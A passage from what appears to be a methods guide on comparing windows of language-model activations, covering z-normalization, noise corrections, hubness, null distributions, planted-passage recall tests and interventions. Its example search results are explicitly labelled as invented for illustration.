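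### When the level is part of the pattern

A window's mean level sometimes matters even in sensor data. In *KV-match*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017) searched a recording from an accelerometer on a person's hand for windows similar to one in which the person was lying down. The four best z-normalized matches all came from other activities, such as sitting. None of the other windows of lying down reached the top 20, although their mean level would have identified them easily.

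Mondal, Akbarinia and Masseglia, in *Efficient Algorithms for Knowledge Discovery from Time Series*, found similar failures in recordings of sheep. A z-normalized search matched windows of running and walking to windows with values in a completely different range, while a raw search found neighbors in the same range. In two heart recordings, z-normalization hid anomalies that raw distance exposed. One anomaly stood out because its values were mostly below −2, which is information that z-normalization removes. The paper also shows three queries for which z-normalization found the better match. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that either distance can fail but not how often.

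In activations, a steady level may be the feature of interest. Suppose a dimension stays near 5 in French text and near 0 in English text, and fluctuates by about 0.2 in both. Z-normalizing each window leaves only the fluctuations, so a French window and an English window are no further apart in this dimension than two French windows. The difference between the languages appears only in windows that contain a switch from one to the other.

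The next layer receives each dimension's average level over the window, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm rescale the entries of one token's vector and neither subtracts a dimension's average over neighboring tokens. So the main argument for ignoring vector length, that later layers receive only normalized vectors, doesn't justify ignoring each dimension's level.

Z-normalization makes more sense for studying how activations change from token to token, regardless of language or topic. It removes most of the slow-changing information about topic and style, so fewer windows match only because they come from the same document. It also cancels the growth of activations with depth, which helps when comparing layers.

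A researcher can estimate how much information z-normalization removes by splitting each dimension's variance into the variance of the window means and the average variance within windows. If successive tokens were independent, the window means would account for 1/m of the total, or about 6% for m = 16. A much larger share means that z-normalization removes a lot of structure. Whether that structure matters depends on the question, so it helps to read some windows with unusually high and low means.

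### Earlier scaling cancels, but whitening does not

Suppose a researcher first replaces every value x of a dimension by ax + b, with a positive a. The window's mean μ becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation σ becomes aσ, so

((ax + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ)/σ.

Corpus standardization does not change the z-normalized values, so a z-normalized search returns the same matches with or without it. This agreement follows from the algebra and is not evidence that the matches are robust.

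Subtracting the corpus mean can still reduce rounding errors. Fast programs compute a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For a dimension with a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance is 32,400.09 − 32,400 = 0.09. At 32-bit precision, rounding 32,400.09 alone can cause an error of about 1% in the variance, and running sums accumulate such errors.

Whitening changes the result because it mixes dimensions before the z-normalization. With PCA whitening, z-normalization cancels the division by each component's standard deviation, even if a ridge term is included, so the result is the same as z-normalizing the principal components. With ZCA whitening, the scaling doesn't cancel, because the final rotation mixes the components again.

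Using principal components also removes the dependence on the model's axes. But normalizing them gives every component the same weight, including thousands with almost no variance, so it is important to keep only the leading ones.

Z-normalization also doesn't cancel the effects of operations that treat tokens differently, such as capping large values or dividing each vector by its length. These operations should come first so that the window means and standard deviations reflect them.

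### Massive activations have limited influence

If two windows of m tokens have correlation r in a dimension, that dimension adds 2m(1 − r) to the squared distance, which is never more than 4m, however large the activations are. With 16 tokens, the maximum is 64, while two unrelated windows with 4,096 dimensions have a total squared distance of about 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072. The two dimensions with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B can therefore add at most 128, or about 0.1% of that total.

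After normalization, the size of a spike hardly matters. If one of the 16 values is far larger than the rest, it becomes about 3.87 (√15) and the others become about −0.26, whether the spike was 500 or 2,500. The correlation between two windows in that dimension is almost 1 if their spikes are at the same offset and about −0.07 if they are at different offsets.

Limiting each dimension doesn't help if a token is unusual in many dimensions at once. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector can point in nearly the same direction in different texts. Suppose the first token differs from the other tokens by three standard deviations in a tenth of the dimensions, always in the same direction. Two unrelated opening windows of 16 tokens then have a correlation of about 0.36 in those dimensions and 0.036 averaged across all dimensions. This average is small but higher than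 that of the genuine match in the next example, so excluding the first token is still worthwhile.

### Flat, noisy dimensions get full weight

Giving every dimension the same limited influence also means that a dimension that barely changes counts as much as one that changes a lot. Corpus standardization has a similar weakness, but z-normalization makes it worse by setting a new scale in every window. A dimension that is informative in most of the text can add only noise in a window where it barely changes.

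Suppose two windows of 16 tokens match perfectly in 100 of 4,096 dimensions and are unrelated in the rest. How clearly the match stands out can be calculated in four steps:

1. The mean correlation is 100/4,096 = 0.024. The distance is therefore 357.6, only 1.2% below the 362.0 expected for unrelated windows.
2. In one dimension, the correlation between unrelated windows varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1) = 0.258.
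3. If the dimensions are independent, the average over all of them has a standard deviation of 0.258/√4096 = 0.004. The match is then about 6 standard deviations above chance.
4. If the dimensions behave like only 50 independent ones, the standard deviation is 0.258/√50 = 0.037. The match is then only about 0.7 standard deviations above chance.

Among 10,000 unrelated windows, the closest one typically falls about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean by chance. If the dimensions were independent, the match would easily be closer than that. With 50 effective dimensions, about a quarter of the unrelated windows would appear closer than the match.

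The effective number of dimensions is roughly the participation ratio of the corpus-standardized activations, so it is easy to estimate. The covariance between the chance correlations in two dimensions is proportional to the square of the correlation between those dimensions, and adding up these covariances gives the participation ratio. An effective number of 50 isn't especially pessimistic. Parupudi measured a participation ratio of 0.2% of the dimensions for sentence embeddings from Qwen2.5-7B, which would be about 8 out of 4,096, although those embeddings weren't standardized.

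### De Paepe's noise correction

The same problem occurs in a single dimension. When a signal is nearly flat, dividing by its small standard deviation enlarges the noise. In *Eliminating Noise in the Matrix Profile*, De Paepe, Janssens and Van Hoecke drew three pairs of straight lines with different slopes and added the same noise to each pair. The raw distances were equal, but the z-normalized distance was 7.61 for the flattest pair and 1.81 for the steepest.

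They derived how much distance the noise adds:

1. Let two windows contain the same signal, with variance σ²(S), plus separate random noise with variance σ²(N). Both windows then have variance σ²(S) + σ²(N).
2. Subtracting one normalized window from the other cancels the signal and leaves only the difference in noise, divided by the windows' standard deviation.
3. The expected squared distance is therefore

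E[Z²] = (2m + 2) · σ²(N) / (σ²(S) + σ²(N)).

With m = 16, this is 0.34 if the signal's variance is 100 times that of the noise. If the signal is completely flat, it is 34, about the same as for two unrelated windows.

The correction subtracts this amount from the squared distance:

Z′ = √(Z² − (2m + 2) · σ²(N) / max(σ(x), σ(y))²).

Using the larger of the two standard deviations keeps the correction small when the windows differ. A program has to apply the correction before choosing the nearest neighbor, because the correction can change which window is nearest. The program also has to replace negative values under the square root with zero.

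The factor 2m + 2 is slightly too high because its derivation treats the noise at one point as independent of the window's average noise, which includes that point. For pure noise, the expected correlation is zero, so the expected squared distance should be 2m, or 32 for m = 16. The error is about 6% at that length and shrinks as windows get longer.

De Paepe and colleagues first tested the correction on a sine wave of 2,000 points, with an anomaly made by raising ten points by 0.5. They searched for the window farthest from its nearest neighbor. Without noise, the anomaly stood out. After they added noise with a variance of 0.01, the six most unusual windows were all flat parts of the wave. With the correction, the anomaly again ranked as the most unusual, and the distance of most other windows fell to zero. The correction became unreliable at a noise variance of about 0.06 and useless at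 0.25.

They then searched 17 recordings of server activity containing 30 known anomalies, stopping after ten wrong guesses in each recording. The corrected distance found 28 anomalies with 56 wrong guesses, and the ordinary one found 24 with 80. In one recording, the correction made the results worse because the part used to estimate the noise was much noisier than the rest. The estimate was so high that every window seemed to have an exact match.

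The correction also helped locate the moment when a person changed from one quiet activity to another in data from three accelerometers on the chest. The average error fell from 9.6% to 6.1% of the recording's length for the change from lying to sitting, and from 16.9% to 10.3% for sitting to standing. Many flat windows now had several exact matches, so the program had to pick one at random to keep the order of the calculation from determining the neighbor.

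Three simpler remedies didn't work. Shorter windows made the anomaly more visible but also increased the effect of noise. Smoothing the recording left some noise, which z-normalization then amplified. Ignoring flat windows requires a cutoff for flatness and loses any pattern in which flatness is meaningful.

### Applying the correction to activations

No published study seems to have tried this correction on activations, and it isn't obvious what would count as noise. Activations have no measurement error, because the same text gives the same values apart from small numerical differences. The noise variance would have to represent variation the researcher considers irrelevant.

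De Paepe and colleagues estimated the noise from the 5th percentile of the standard deviations of all windows. This works if at least 5% of the windows are flat. If a dimension fluctuates randomly in every window, the 5th percentile for 16-token windows is about two-thirds of its usual standard deviation. The correction would then remove roughly 40% of the squared distance even between unrelated windows.

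A simpler option is to divide by √(σ² + ε²), where ε is the small constant from corpus standardization and σ is now the standard deviation within the window. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both windows. If its values in one window are unrelated to those in the other, it adds about 2 to the squared distance instead of 32. Because ε is fixed, scaling a dimension beforehand now changes the result, so the activations need corpus standardization first.

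A drawback of this option is that flat windows can seem moderately close to everything. In a dimension that is flat in one window and active in the other, the squared distance is about m, half the squared distance between two unrelated active windows.

### How software treats constant windows

If a dimension has the same value at every token of a window, its standard deviation is zero and the z-normalized distance is undefined. Mondal and colleagues describe this as a frequent problem in real recordings. In a seismic dataset with long stable stretches, raw distance found outliers that z-normalized methods could not.

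Exactly constant windows are rare in a residual stream at full precision, but rounding to bfloat16 can create them in a dimension that varies little around a large mean. They are much more common with sparse autoencoder features, which are zero at most tokens.

STUMPY marks constant windows separately. In the functions that identify which dimensions match, it replaces the normalized values of these windows with zeros. The distance between two constant windows is then zero, even if one has the value 0 and the other 500. The squared distance between a constant window and an ordinary one is m, the same as between two ordinary windows with a correlation of 0.5.

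With sparse features, this rule could make two windows match mainly because the same features are inactive in both. A raw search avoids this, as does one restricted to features that are active in at least one of the two windows. The rule can be useful for ordinary dimensions. STUMPY's `T_subseq_isconstant` parameter lets the user decide which windows count as constant, and marking all nearly flat windows as constant keeps normalization from amplifying their noise.

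### Options between raw and z-normalized distance

A researcher can ignore a dimension's level without also ignoring the size of its fluctuations. The table shows what each option removes from a dimension.

| Option | Level | Size of fluctuations | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Euclidean | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Mean subtraction only | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| z-normalization with limits | Removed if the difference is small | Removed if the ratio is close to 1 | Kept |
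| z-normalization | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Linear-trend normalization | Removed | Removed | Removed |

**Mean subtraction.** Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call the distance between mean-subtracted windows the zero-mean distance. They recommend it when the size of the fluctuations is meaningful and use z-normalization when anomalies differ mainly in shape. They choose between the two for each dataset by testing both on validation data.

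In the earlier example with the query (10, 11, 12, 11), the shifted copy B still has distance zero after mean subtraction, while candidate A is at 1.41 and candidate C is at 1.66. Z-normalization ranks C ahead of A, but mean subtraction reverses that order because it preserves differences in scale, and C fluctuates about twice as much as the query.

For whole activation windows with mean vectors x̄ and ȳ, the squared zero-mean distance is

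D² − m‖x̄ − ȳ‖²,

where D is the raw distance. A fast raw search therefore needs only one more table, with the distances between the window means. Unlike z-normalization, this distance gives little weight to flat dimensions and doesn't change if someone rotates the space. On the other hand, it doesn't limit massive activations, and earlier scaling affects it. It works best after masking the spikes and standardizing over the corpus.

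**Limits on shift and scale.** Wu and colleagues keep the z-normalized distance but accept a candidate y for the query x only if

|μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ β and 1/α ≤ σ(y)/σ(x) ≤ α.

One of their examples is a strain gauge on a bridge. Every passing truck produces the same shape, but the level depends on the truck's weight, so a limit on the difference in means finds trucks of similar weight. They also examined the best motif pair in each of ten common datasets, found without any limits. Within each pair, the means differed by at most 15% of the data's range and the standard deviations by a factor of at most 1.61, so mild limits would have kept these pairs.

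Separate limits are impractical with thousands of dimensions. If a true match had a 99.9% chance of meeting the limits in each dimension, and the dimensions were independent, it would meet the limits in all 4,096 only 1.7% of the time. A single limit on ‖x̄ − ȳ‖ after corpus standardization is better, perhaps with another on the overall size of the fluctuations.

**Linear-trend normalization.** Germain and colleagues fit a straight line to each dimension in the window, subtract it and scale what remains to length one. They do this to prevent matches between stretches of slow drift, because z-normalization makes all nearly straight rising stretches look alike, whatever their slope. In one of their synthetic series, matching with z-normalization returned such a pair instead of the real motif.

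Removing the trend improved detection of known patterns. AUROC rose from 0.94 to 1.00 on synthetic data, from 0.80 to 0.85 on pulse recordings and from 0.96 to 0.97 on heart recordings. Computation time was about the same as for z-normalization.

Removing the trend from each dimension could help when comparing activations if many dimensions drift over a window. The correlation in a drifting dimension is close to 1 or −1, depending on whether the two windows drift in the same direction. For unrelated windows of 16 tokens, the correlation therefore has a standard deviation of almost 1 instead of 0.258, which makes real matches harder to detect. In other dimensions, removing the trend only raises the standard deviation from 1/√(m − 1) to 1/√(m − 2), or from 0.258 to 0.267 for m = 16 tokens. But a steady rise may also be meaningful, for instance if a dimension encodes a running count of the words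 in a sentence.

### Selecting the best-matching dimensions

Multidimensional matrix profiles average only the k best-matching dimensions for each pair of windows, so that the others don't hide a match. STUMPY returns results for every k from 1 to d in one run. Its `include` option forces chosen dimensions into the average, and its `subspace` function lists the dimensions behind a match.

The right k is rarely known in advance. STUMPY's `mdl` function offers one way to choose it. It rounds the values to a limited number of levels (8 bits by default) and calculates, for each k, how many bits it takes to describe one window using the other. The k that needs the fewest bits is a natural choice. There seems to be no published test of this method with thousands of dimensions.

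Selecting dimensions can make a match much clearer. In the example with 100 perfectly matching dimensions, the best 80 have a correlation of 1. If the dimensions are independent, the best 80 of 4,096 in an unrelated window have an average correlation of about 0.59, and the highest average among 10,000 such windows is about 0.63. The true match is then unmistakable, even though its distance over all dimensions was only 1.2% below normal.

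Correlated dimensions weaken this advantage. Suppose the 4,096 dimensions form 50 groups of about 80, and all dimensions in a group move together. A chance match in one dimension is then a match in its whole group. Among 10,000 unrelated windows, the best group would have a correlation of about 0.89. A perfect match would still rank first, but a genuine match with a correlation of 0.85 would not.

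A researcher should therefore compare each result with the distance between unrelated windows over their own best k dimensions, using the same k. The expected distance over all dimensions is the wrong reference, because choosing the best dimensions makes every pair look closer. Another option is to reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components before the search, which leaves fewer correlated dimensions to choose from.

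### Choosing the window length

Short windows make z-normalized distances noisy. With two tokens, the normalized values are always 1 and −1, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1. As windows get longer, the correlation between unrelated windows varies less. But a window longer than the pattern also includes tokens that don't match.

The table continues the example with 100 perfectly matching dimensions out of 4,096 and an effective number of 50. It shows how many standard deviations above chance the match is, first if it fills the whole window and then if it lasts only 16 tokens.

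| Window length | Chance variation in one dimension | Match fills the window | Match lasts 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The best window is about as long as the pattern. When the window is four times as long as the pattern, the average correlation falls to a quarter but the noise only halves. These figures apply when successive tokens are independent. If neighboring tokens have a correlation of 0.5 that fades with distance, the noise is about 30% higher.

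Window length also determines which features z-normalization removes as a constant level. A feature that stays on for 40 tokens is constant in most 16-token windows, so z-normalization removes it. In a 64-token window, the same feature appears as a rise followed by a fall, which z-normalization preserves.

The closest evidence on activations comes from Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*. They made tiny changes to the input vectors of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and measured how far its activations diverged from the original ones. Distances between single tokens' vectors were "often noisy" and barely reflected differences in meaning, so they used sliding windows of 16 tokens. Windows of 8 and 32 tokens gave similar results.

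This supports comparing windows instead of single tokens, but it provides little evidence about z-normalization. The main distance was cosine, sometimes computed after averaging the vectors in each window. Averaging keeps the level and discards the shape, the opposite of what z-normalization does. The agreement between window lengths is also weak evidence, because it concerns the estimated speed of divergence, and the curves used to estimate that speed generally fitted the data poorly.

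They also compared every token of a generated text with every other token by cosine and marked the closest 3% or 5% of pairs on a plot. When two stretches stay similar for several tokens, the marks form a diagonal line. After the first layer, most marks were isolated points, but deeper layers had many short diagonals of different lengths. A researcher could use the same plot of their own activations to choose window lengths that match the typical diagonals. Very regular text, such as a list of similar suggestions, is best left out because it produces its own stripes and grids.

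## Checking that the matches are real

A motif search always returns matches, because every window has a nearest neighbor even in random data. The checks below start with comparisons of search results and end with experiments on the model. Each way of failing points back to a particular choice of distance or preprocessing. (Procedures and calculations that name no source are suggestions and derivations, and no published study seems to have tested them on activation windows.)

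### Comparing neighbor lists

Suppose two searches use different distances, and each returns the k nearest neighbors of every window. Their neighbor-list overlap is the share of neighbors that appear in both lists, averaged over all windows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated searches over n windows have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1).

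This chance level doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which makes overlap safer than many measures that use the distances themselves. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts. Before they corrected for chance, better language models appeared to resemble vision models more under a popular measure based on all pairwise products (a correlation of 0.86). The correction reduced this correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85.

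A list of neighboring windows should keep a neighbor only if no neighbor at a smaller distance starts within m tokens of it. Otherwise the list may contain ten shifted copies of one match. When comparing two lists, neighbors that start at most m/2 tokens apart should count as the same. With m = 8, each neighbor covers nine starting positions, so the chance overlap is about 9k/n, or 0.09% for k = 10 and n = 100,000.

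To see how much overlap is achievable, run one search twice, with means and standard deviations from two halves of the corpus sample. If those lists overlap by 80%, then 75% between two different distances is good agreement. (This doesn't work for within-window z-normalization, which cancels the corpus statistics and always gives 100%.)

If the overlap is low, changing one choice at a time until it rises can help find the cause, much as the removal test deletes the largest dimensions to see whether similarities change. If flattened cosine and mean token cosine give different results only when first tokens are present, massive activations are the likely cause. If raw distance and mean token cosine give different results, that suggests vector length is the cause. If raw and z-normalized searches still differ after corpus standardization, the window means and the dimensions that are nearly flat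 within windows are worth checking.

### What chance alone produces

A null distribution shows which values a measure takes when there is nothing to find. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. It reports the cosine between the updates that adjacent layers add at the same token. In five of seven model families, the cosine was clearly negative, averaging about −0.2, which suggests that each layer partly undoes what the previous one added.

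The baseline for these values pairs the update of one layer at one token with the update of the next layer at a different token. In layers 4 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, these mismatched pairs had cosines with a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. Cosines between random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. The mismatched cosines vary more because the updates are anisotropic, with 80% of their variance in 500 to 800 directions.

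Patrawala and colleagues count a cosine of −0.1 or lower as a correction. They took this cutoff from a valley between two peaks in the distribution of real cosines, then used the nulls to assess it. The cutoff is about six standard deviations from zero for random vectors but only about three in the mismatched data, so the theoretical null would have exaggerated the evidence.

A nearest-neighbor search needs a stricter standard because it picks the best of many comparisons. If the null values are normally distributed, about 0.16% of them fall below the cutoff of −0.1, which is 2.95 standard deviations below the mean. A single query against 10,000 unrelated windows would therefore produce about 16 false matches.

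Gröger and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with simulated models that had no relationship to each other. The best score over all pairs of layers was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two, and correcting each pair separately didn't fix this. Their solution is to repeat the selection step in every null sample. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adopts the same procedure. For a window search, it becomes:

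1. Record the distance from the query to its nearest neighbor.
2. Build a pool of artificial windows, as many as there were candidates in the search.
3. Record the smallest distance from the query to any window in the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times with new pools.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of pools with an equal or smaller distance) / (K + 1).

With K = 200, the smallest possible p is 0.005. About five of 1,000 query windows would reach it by chance, so a long list of matches also needs a correction for multiple tests.

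The **mismatched tokens** check compares real matches with artificial windows, each made of m vectors from random tokens in other documents. A real match that is no closer than these windows is probably due to chance, and the usual fix is to use a longer window or fewer noisy dimensions.

This null is too lenient when successive tokens resemble each other. If the cosine of one token pair has a standard deviation of 0.033, the mean over 16 independent pairs has a standard deviation of 0.008. But if all 16 cosines rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the mean stays at 0.033. Building the artificial windows from blocks of several successive tokens preserves some of this dependence, while using windows from a separate corpus that is unlikely to contain the pattern preserves all of it.

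Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested whether layers at similar relative depths in 24 language models have more similar neighbor lists than other layers. Their conclusion held when they accounted for dependence between nearby layers, but the evidence was much weaker. The largest p-value for any two models was 0.0000008 when they treated all layer pairs as independent, 0.005 when they resampled in blocks of 5 × 5 adjacent layers, and 0.015 with blocks of 10 × 10.

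**Shuffled token order.** Here each artificial window is a real candidate with its m recorded vectors in random order. Shuffling the vectors keeps each one intact, whereas shuffling the words and running the model again would change the vectors themselves. For raw distance, the average over all orders has a simple formula. Let x̄ and ȳ be the mean vectors of the two windows, and let V(X) and V(Y) be the summed squared distances of each window's tokens from its mean. Then

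average D² over all orders = m‖x̄ − ȳ‖² + V(X) + V(Y).

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the query (10, 11, 12, 11) and candidate A, (11, 10, 12, 11), have a squared distance of 2. The average over all orders of A is 4, so the real order halves the squared distance. If the real order lowers it by only 1 or 2%, the match depends on average content, such as a shared topic. That may be fine when searching for steady states, but a search for sequences of steps then requires subtracting the window means or z-normalizing.

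Some uninformative matches pass the shuffle test. If two unrelated windows of 32 tokens each have a massive activation at the same offset, only 1 in 32 random orders lines up these activations again, so the real order looks unusual. Shared words in the same order have a similar effect.

### Identical tokens, positions and delimiters

Checking each match involves recording how many offsets have the same token, how far each window is from the start of its model input, and where the delimiters are, then comparing the match with control pairs that share these properties. For example, if two windows have the same token at three of eight offsets, suitable controls are other pairs with three shared tokens and similar positions. If the match is no closer than its controls, these surface properties are enough to explain it.

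Two further searches help show how much the matches depend on the words themselves. One uses the vectors before the first layer, where matches reflect the words and, in models like GPT-2, their positions. The other subtracts from each vector the average vector for that token at the chosen layer, though this average is unreliable for tokens that occur only a few times. Matches that appear in the first search and disappear in the second depend mainly on identical words. Changing the distance may not help much with these matches, so it is better to change what is recorded, for example by using a later layer or the updates to the residual stream instead of the stream itself.

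If matched windows often lie equally far from the start of an input, the fix is to subtract the average vector for each position. If they line up at delimiters such as periods or newlines, the fix is to recheck the list of affected tokens and repeat the search without those tokens.

Wolfram and Schein show why it is worth reading the matched texts. They recorded the last token's vector for each of 2,048 web texts and found each text's ten nearest neighbors by cosine. For a text about ice climbing, seven of the ten neighbors were the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, whereas chance would give an overlap of 0.5%. Yet the neighbors were about unrelated subjects, such as a baking quiz and a criminal case in Sweden.

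Many of these texts end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which would explain the match, since the vectors came from the last token. Deleting the endings and repeating the search would test this explanation. At layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model, the lists again shared six of ten neighbors, but none of the Llama model's neighbors had been in its list at layer 10. Wolfram and Schein found no surface feature behind this second set, though they acknowledge that there may be one.

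They also tested 2,048 strings of random characters. Early and late layers of different models often gave the same neighbors, apparently because they matched strings with the same last few characters, such as "Uc". High overlap between two independently trained models can therefore come from a trivial feature of the input.

### Windows that match almost everything

Hubness means that a few points are among the nearest neighbors of very many others. We can measure it with Nₖ(j), the number of windows that have window j among their k nearest neighbors. The average of Nₖ(j) is k, because every window contributes k neighbors. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) uses k = 10 and calls a point a hub if its count is at least 100. It also reports the skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and already high at 3.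 If windows overlap, the queries should start at least m tokens apart, since adjacent queries mostly repeat each other's neighbors.

Hubs arise because some points are slightly closer to everything. If we treat each window as one long vector x, and μ is the mean over all windows, then the average squared distance from x to the others is about ‖x − μ‖² plus the total variance. If x is 10% closer to μ than is typical, its average squared distance is 9.5% lower. After whitening in 768 dimensions, the squared distances between random tokens have a standard deviation of only about 5% of their mean, so a token vector that much closer to μ would have an advantage of almost two standard deviations for every query.

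Nielsen and colleagues found such hubs in five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used Euclidean distance to compare the last-layer vectors of 50,000 short texts from each of three corpora. The counts were highly skewed, and the hubs appeared in the neighbor lists of texts with unrelated meanings. They compared single vectors, so the results don't show how common hubs are among windows.

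The type of hub suggests what to change:

- **Raw distance:** Hubs with short vectors point to a length effect, which centering and scaling each token to unit length should reduce.
- **Cosine:** Hubs close to the mean direction suggest missing or unsuitable centering.
- **z-normalized distance:** Hubs can be constant windows, which seem moderately close to every active window if the software sets their normalized values to zero.

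If hubs remain, a correction can penalize windows that are close to everything. One of the methods that Nielsen and colleagues list, cross-domain similarity local scaling, replaces the similarity s(i, j) with

2s(i, j) − r(i) − r(j),

where r(i) is the average similarity of window i to its k nearest neighbors.

However, hubs should be read before they are deleted, because some are legitimate. When a model predicts the next token, the words most often among its top candidates are common ones such as "the", and Nielsen and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate than others. Similarly, a standard phrase that occurs 500 times should appear in many windows' neighbor lists. Its neighbors also lie close to each other, unlike those of most spurious hubs.

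### Planted passages

The checks so far look for bad matches. A planted test measures how many good ones a search finds, using matches that the researcher has created:

1. Choose a few hundred passages that are at least as long as the window.
2. Insert each passage into two unrelated documents, at different positions and well after the first token.
3. Run the model and record the activations exactly as in the real search.
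4. Use the window from one copy as the query and search the whole corpus.
5. Count how often the window from the other copy comes first. This share is the recall at rank 1.

With 200 passages, a recall of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Every distance should be tested on the same passages, so that the comparison depends only on passages that one distance finds and another misses.

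Recall can fall with depth even when nothing is wrong, because later layers add more information from the context. A large gap in recall between distance measures at the same layer is more informative. If flattened cosine does much worse than mean token cosine, tokens with very long vectors may be the cause. If z-normalization does much worse than raw distance, removing flat dimensions or keeping the window means may help. If all distance measures do poorly, it may help to drop the first few tokens of each passage, where the preceding text may have the most influence.

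Planting identical words mainly tests whether a search can find them in a new context, since the copies can match before any layer has run. A harder test plants passages that use different words but should require the same operation, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text. It also adds decoys that share words with the query but don't require that operation. A search for computations should rank the same-operation passages above the decoys.

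### An invented example

The search results in this example are made up. A researcher plants five passages, and each search covers 100 candidate windows. The table shows the three nearest neighbors of each query, closest first. The other copy of passage 1 is labeled 1′, and so on. H is a window with short vectors, F is a window that is constant in most dimensions, and lowercase letters are ordinary windows.

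| Query | Raw Euclidean | z-normalized | Mean token cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1′**, a, H | **1′**, F, g | **1′**, a, b |
| 2 | H, **2′**, c | **2′**, F, d | **2′**, c, H |
| 3 | H, a, d | F, **3′**, g | **3′**, d, a |
| 4 | **4′**, H, b | F, e, c | **4′**, b, e |
| 5 | H, c, e | **5′**, g, F | c, **5′**, e |

For query 1, the raw and cosine lists share 1′ and a, so their overlap is 2/3. The overlaps below are averages over the five queries.

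| Distance | Recall at rank 1 | Recall without H and F | Overlap with raw | Overlap with z-normalized | Overlap with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Euclidean | 40% | 60% | – | 13% | 73% |
| z-normalized | 60% | 80% | 13% | – | 33% |
| Mean token cosine | 80% | 80% | 73% | 33% | – |

Chance overlap is 3%, and all three pairs of lists overlap more than that. The raw and cosine lists overlap most, but raw distance has the worst recall and cosine the best, so high overlap didn't show that both searches worked.

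H appears in every raw list and F in every z-normalized list. Without these two hubs, z-normalization and cosine have the same recall, although z-normalization misses passage 4 and cosine misses passage 5. The original gap of 20 points came from the treatment of one constant window. Five passages are far too few for a decision, since each one changes the recall by 20 points.

### From similar activations to shared computation

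Even a match under all three distances may not reflect a shared computation. The distances are computed from the same recorded vectors, so identical words or a common topic can affect all of them, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Agreement between separately trained models is stronger evidence, but it can also come from a surface feature, as the Twitter example shows. Different steps can also produce similar vectors, because the residual stream is a sum.

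A null distribution can't settle this either. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both of their nulls assume the layers are independent, while in a real model each layer reads a stream that contains the previous layer's update. The negative cosines could mean that a layer responds to the previous layer's update, or that both layers respond to something else.

They therefore changed the size of one layer's update in the next layer's input while the model ran, from removing it completely to doubling it. The next layer opposed larger updates more strongly, in a nearly linear relationship. This is direct evidence that the next layer responds to the update, although they caution that extreme changes put the model in states it doesn't normally reach.

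In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) combined nearest neighbors with interventions. Their method rotates the residual stream and divides it into subspaces in which each activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbor. They used Euclidean distance because cosine did worse in preliminary tests on toy models.

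Huang and Hahn tested whether GPT-2 Small uses these subspaces by replacing the activation in one subspace with its value from an input that differed in one piece of information, such as the previous token. If a single subspace carries that information, most of the effect should come from replacing that subspace. They measured this concentration on a scale where 0 means the effect is spread evenly and values near 1 mean it is concentrated. Across five tests on mechanisms identified in earlier research, their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random ones and 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on principal components.

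A researcher can also test a match by replacing one window's activations with the other's and measuring how much the model's later predictions change. Any close match will produce a small change simply because the vectors are similar, so the control should shift the activations by the same amount in a different direction. The difference between two unmatched windows, scaled to the same length, is a good choice for this shift. If the matched replacement changes the predictions as much as the control does, the distance measure probably ignores directions that matter to the model.

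This test shows whether the model treats the two states as interchangeable, but not whether it reached them by the same steps. Checking the steps requires intervening earlier, for example by disabling one attention head or feed-forward part at a time in both passages. If the two windows depend on the same computation, disabling the same parts should disrupt both.
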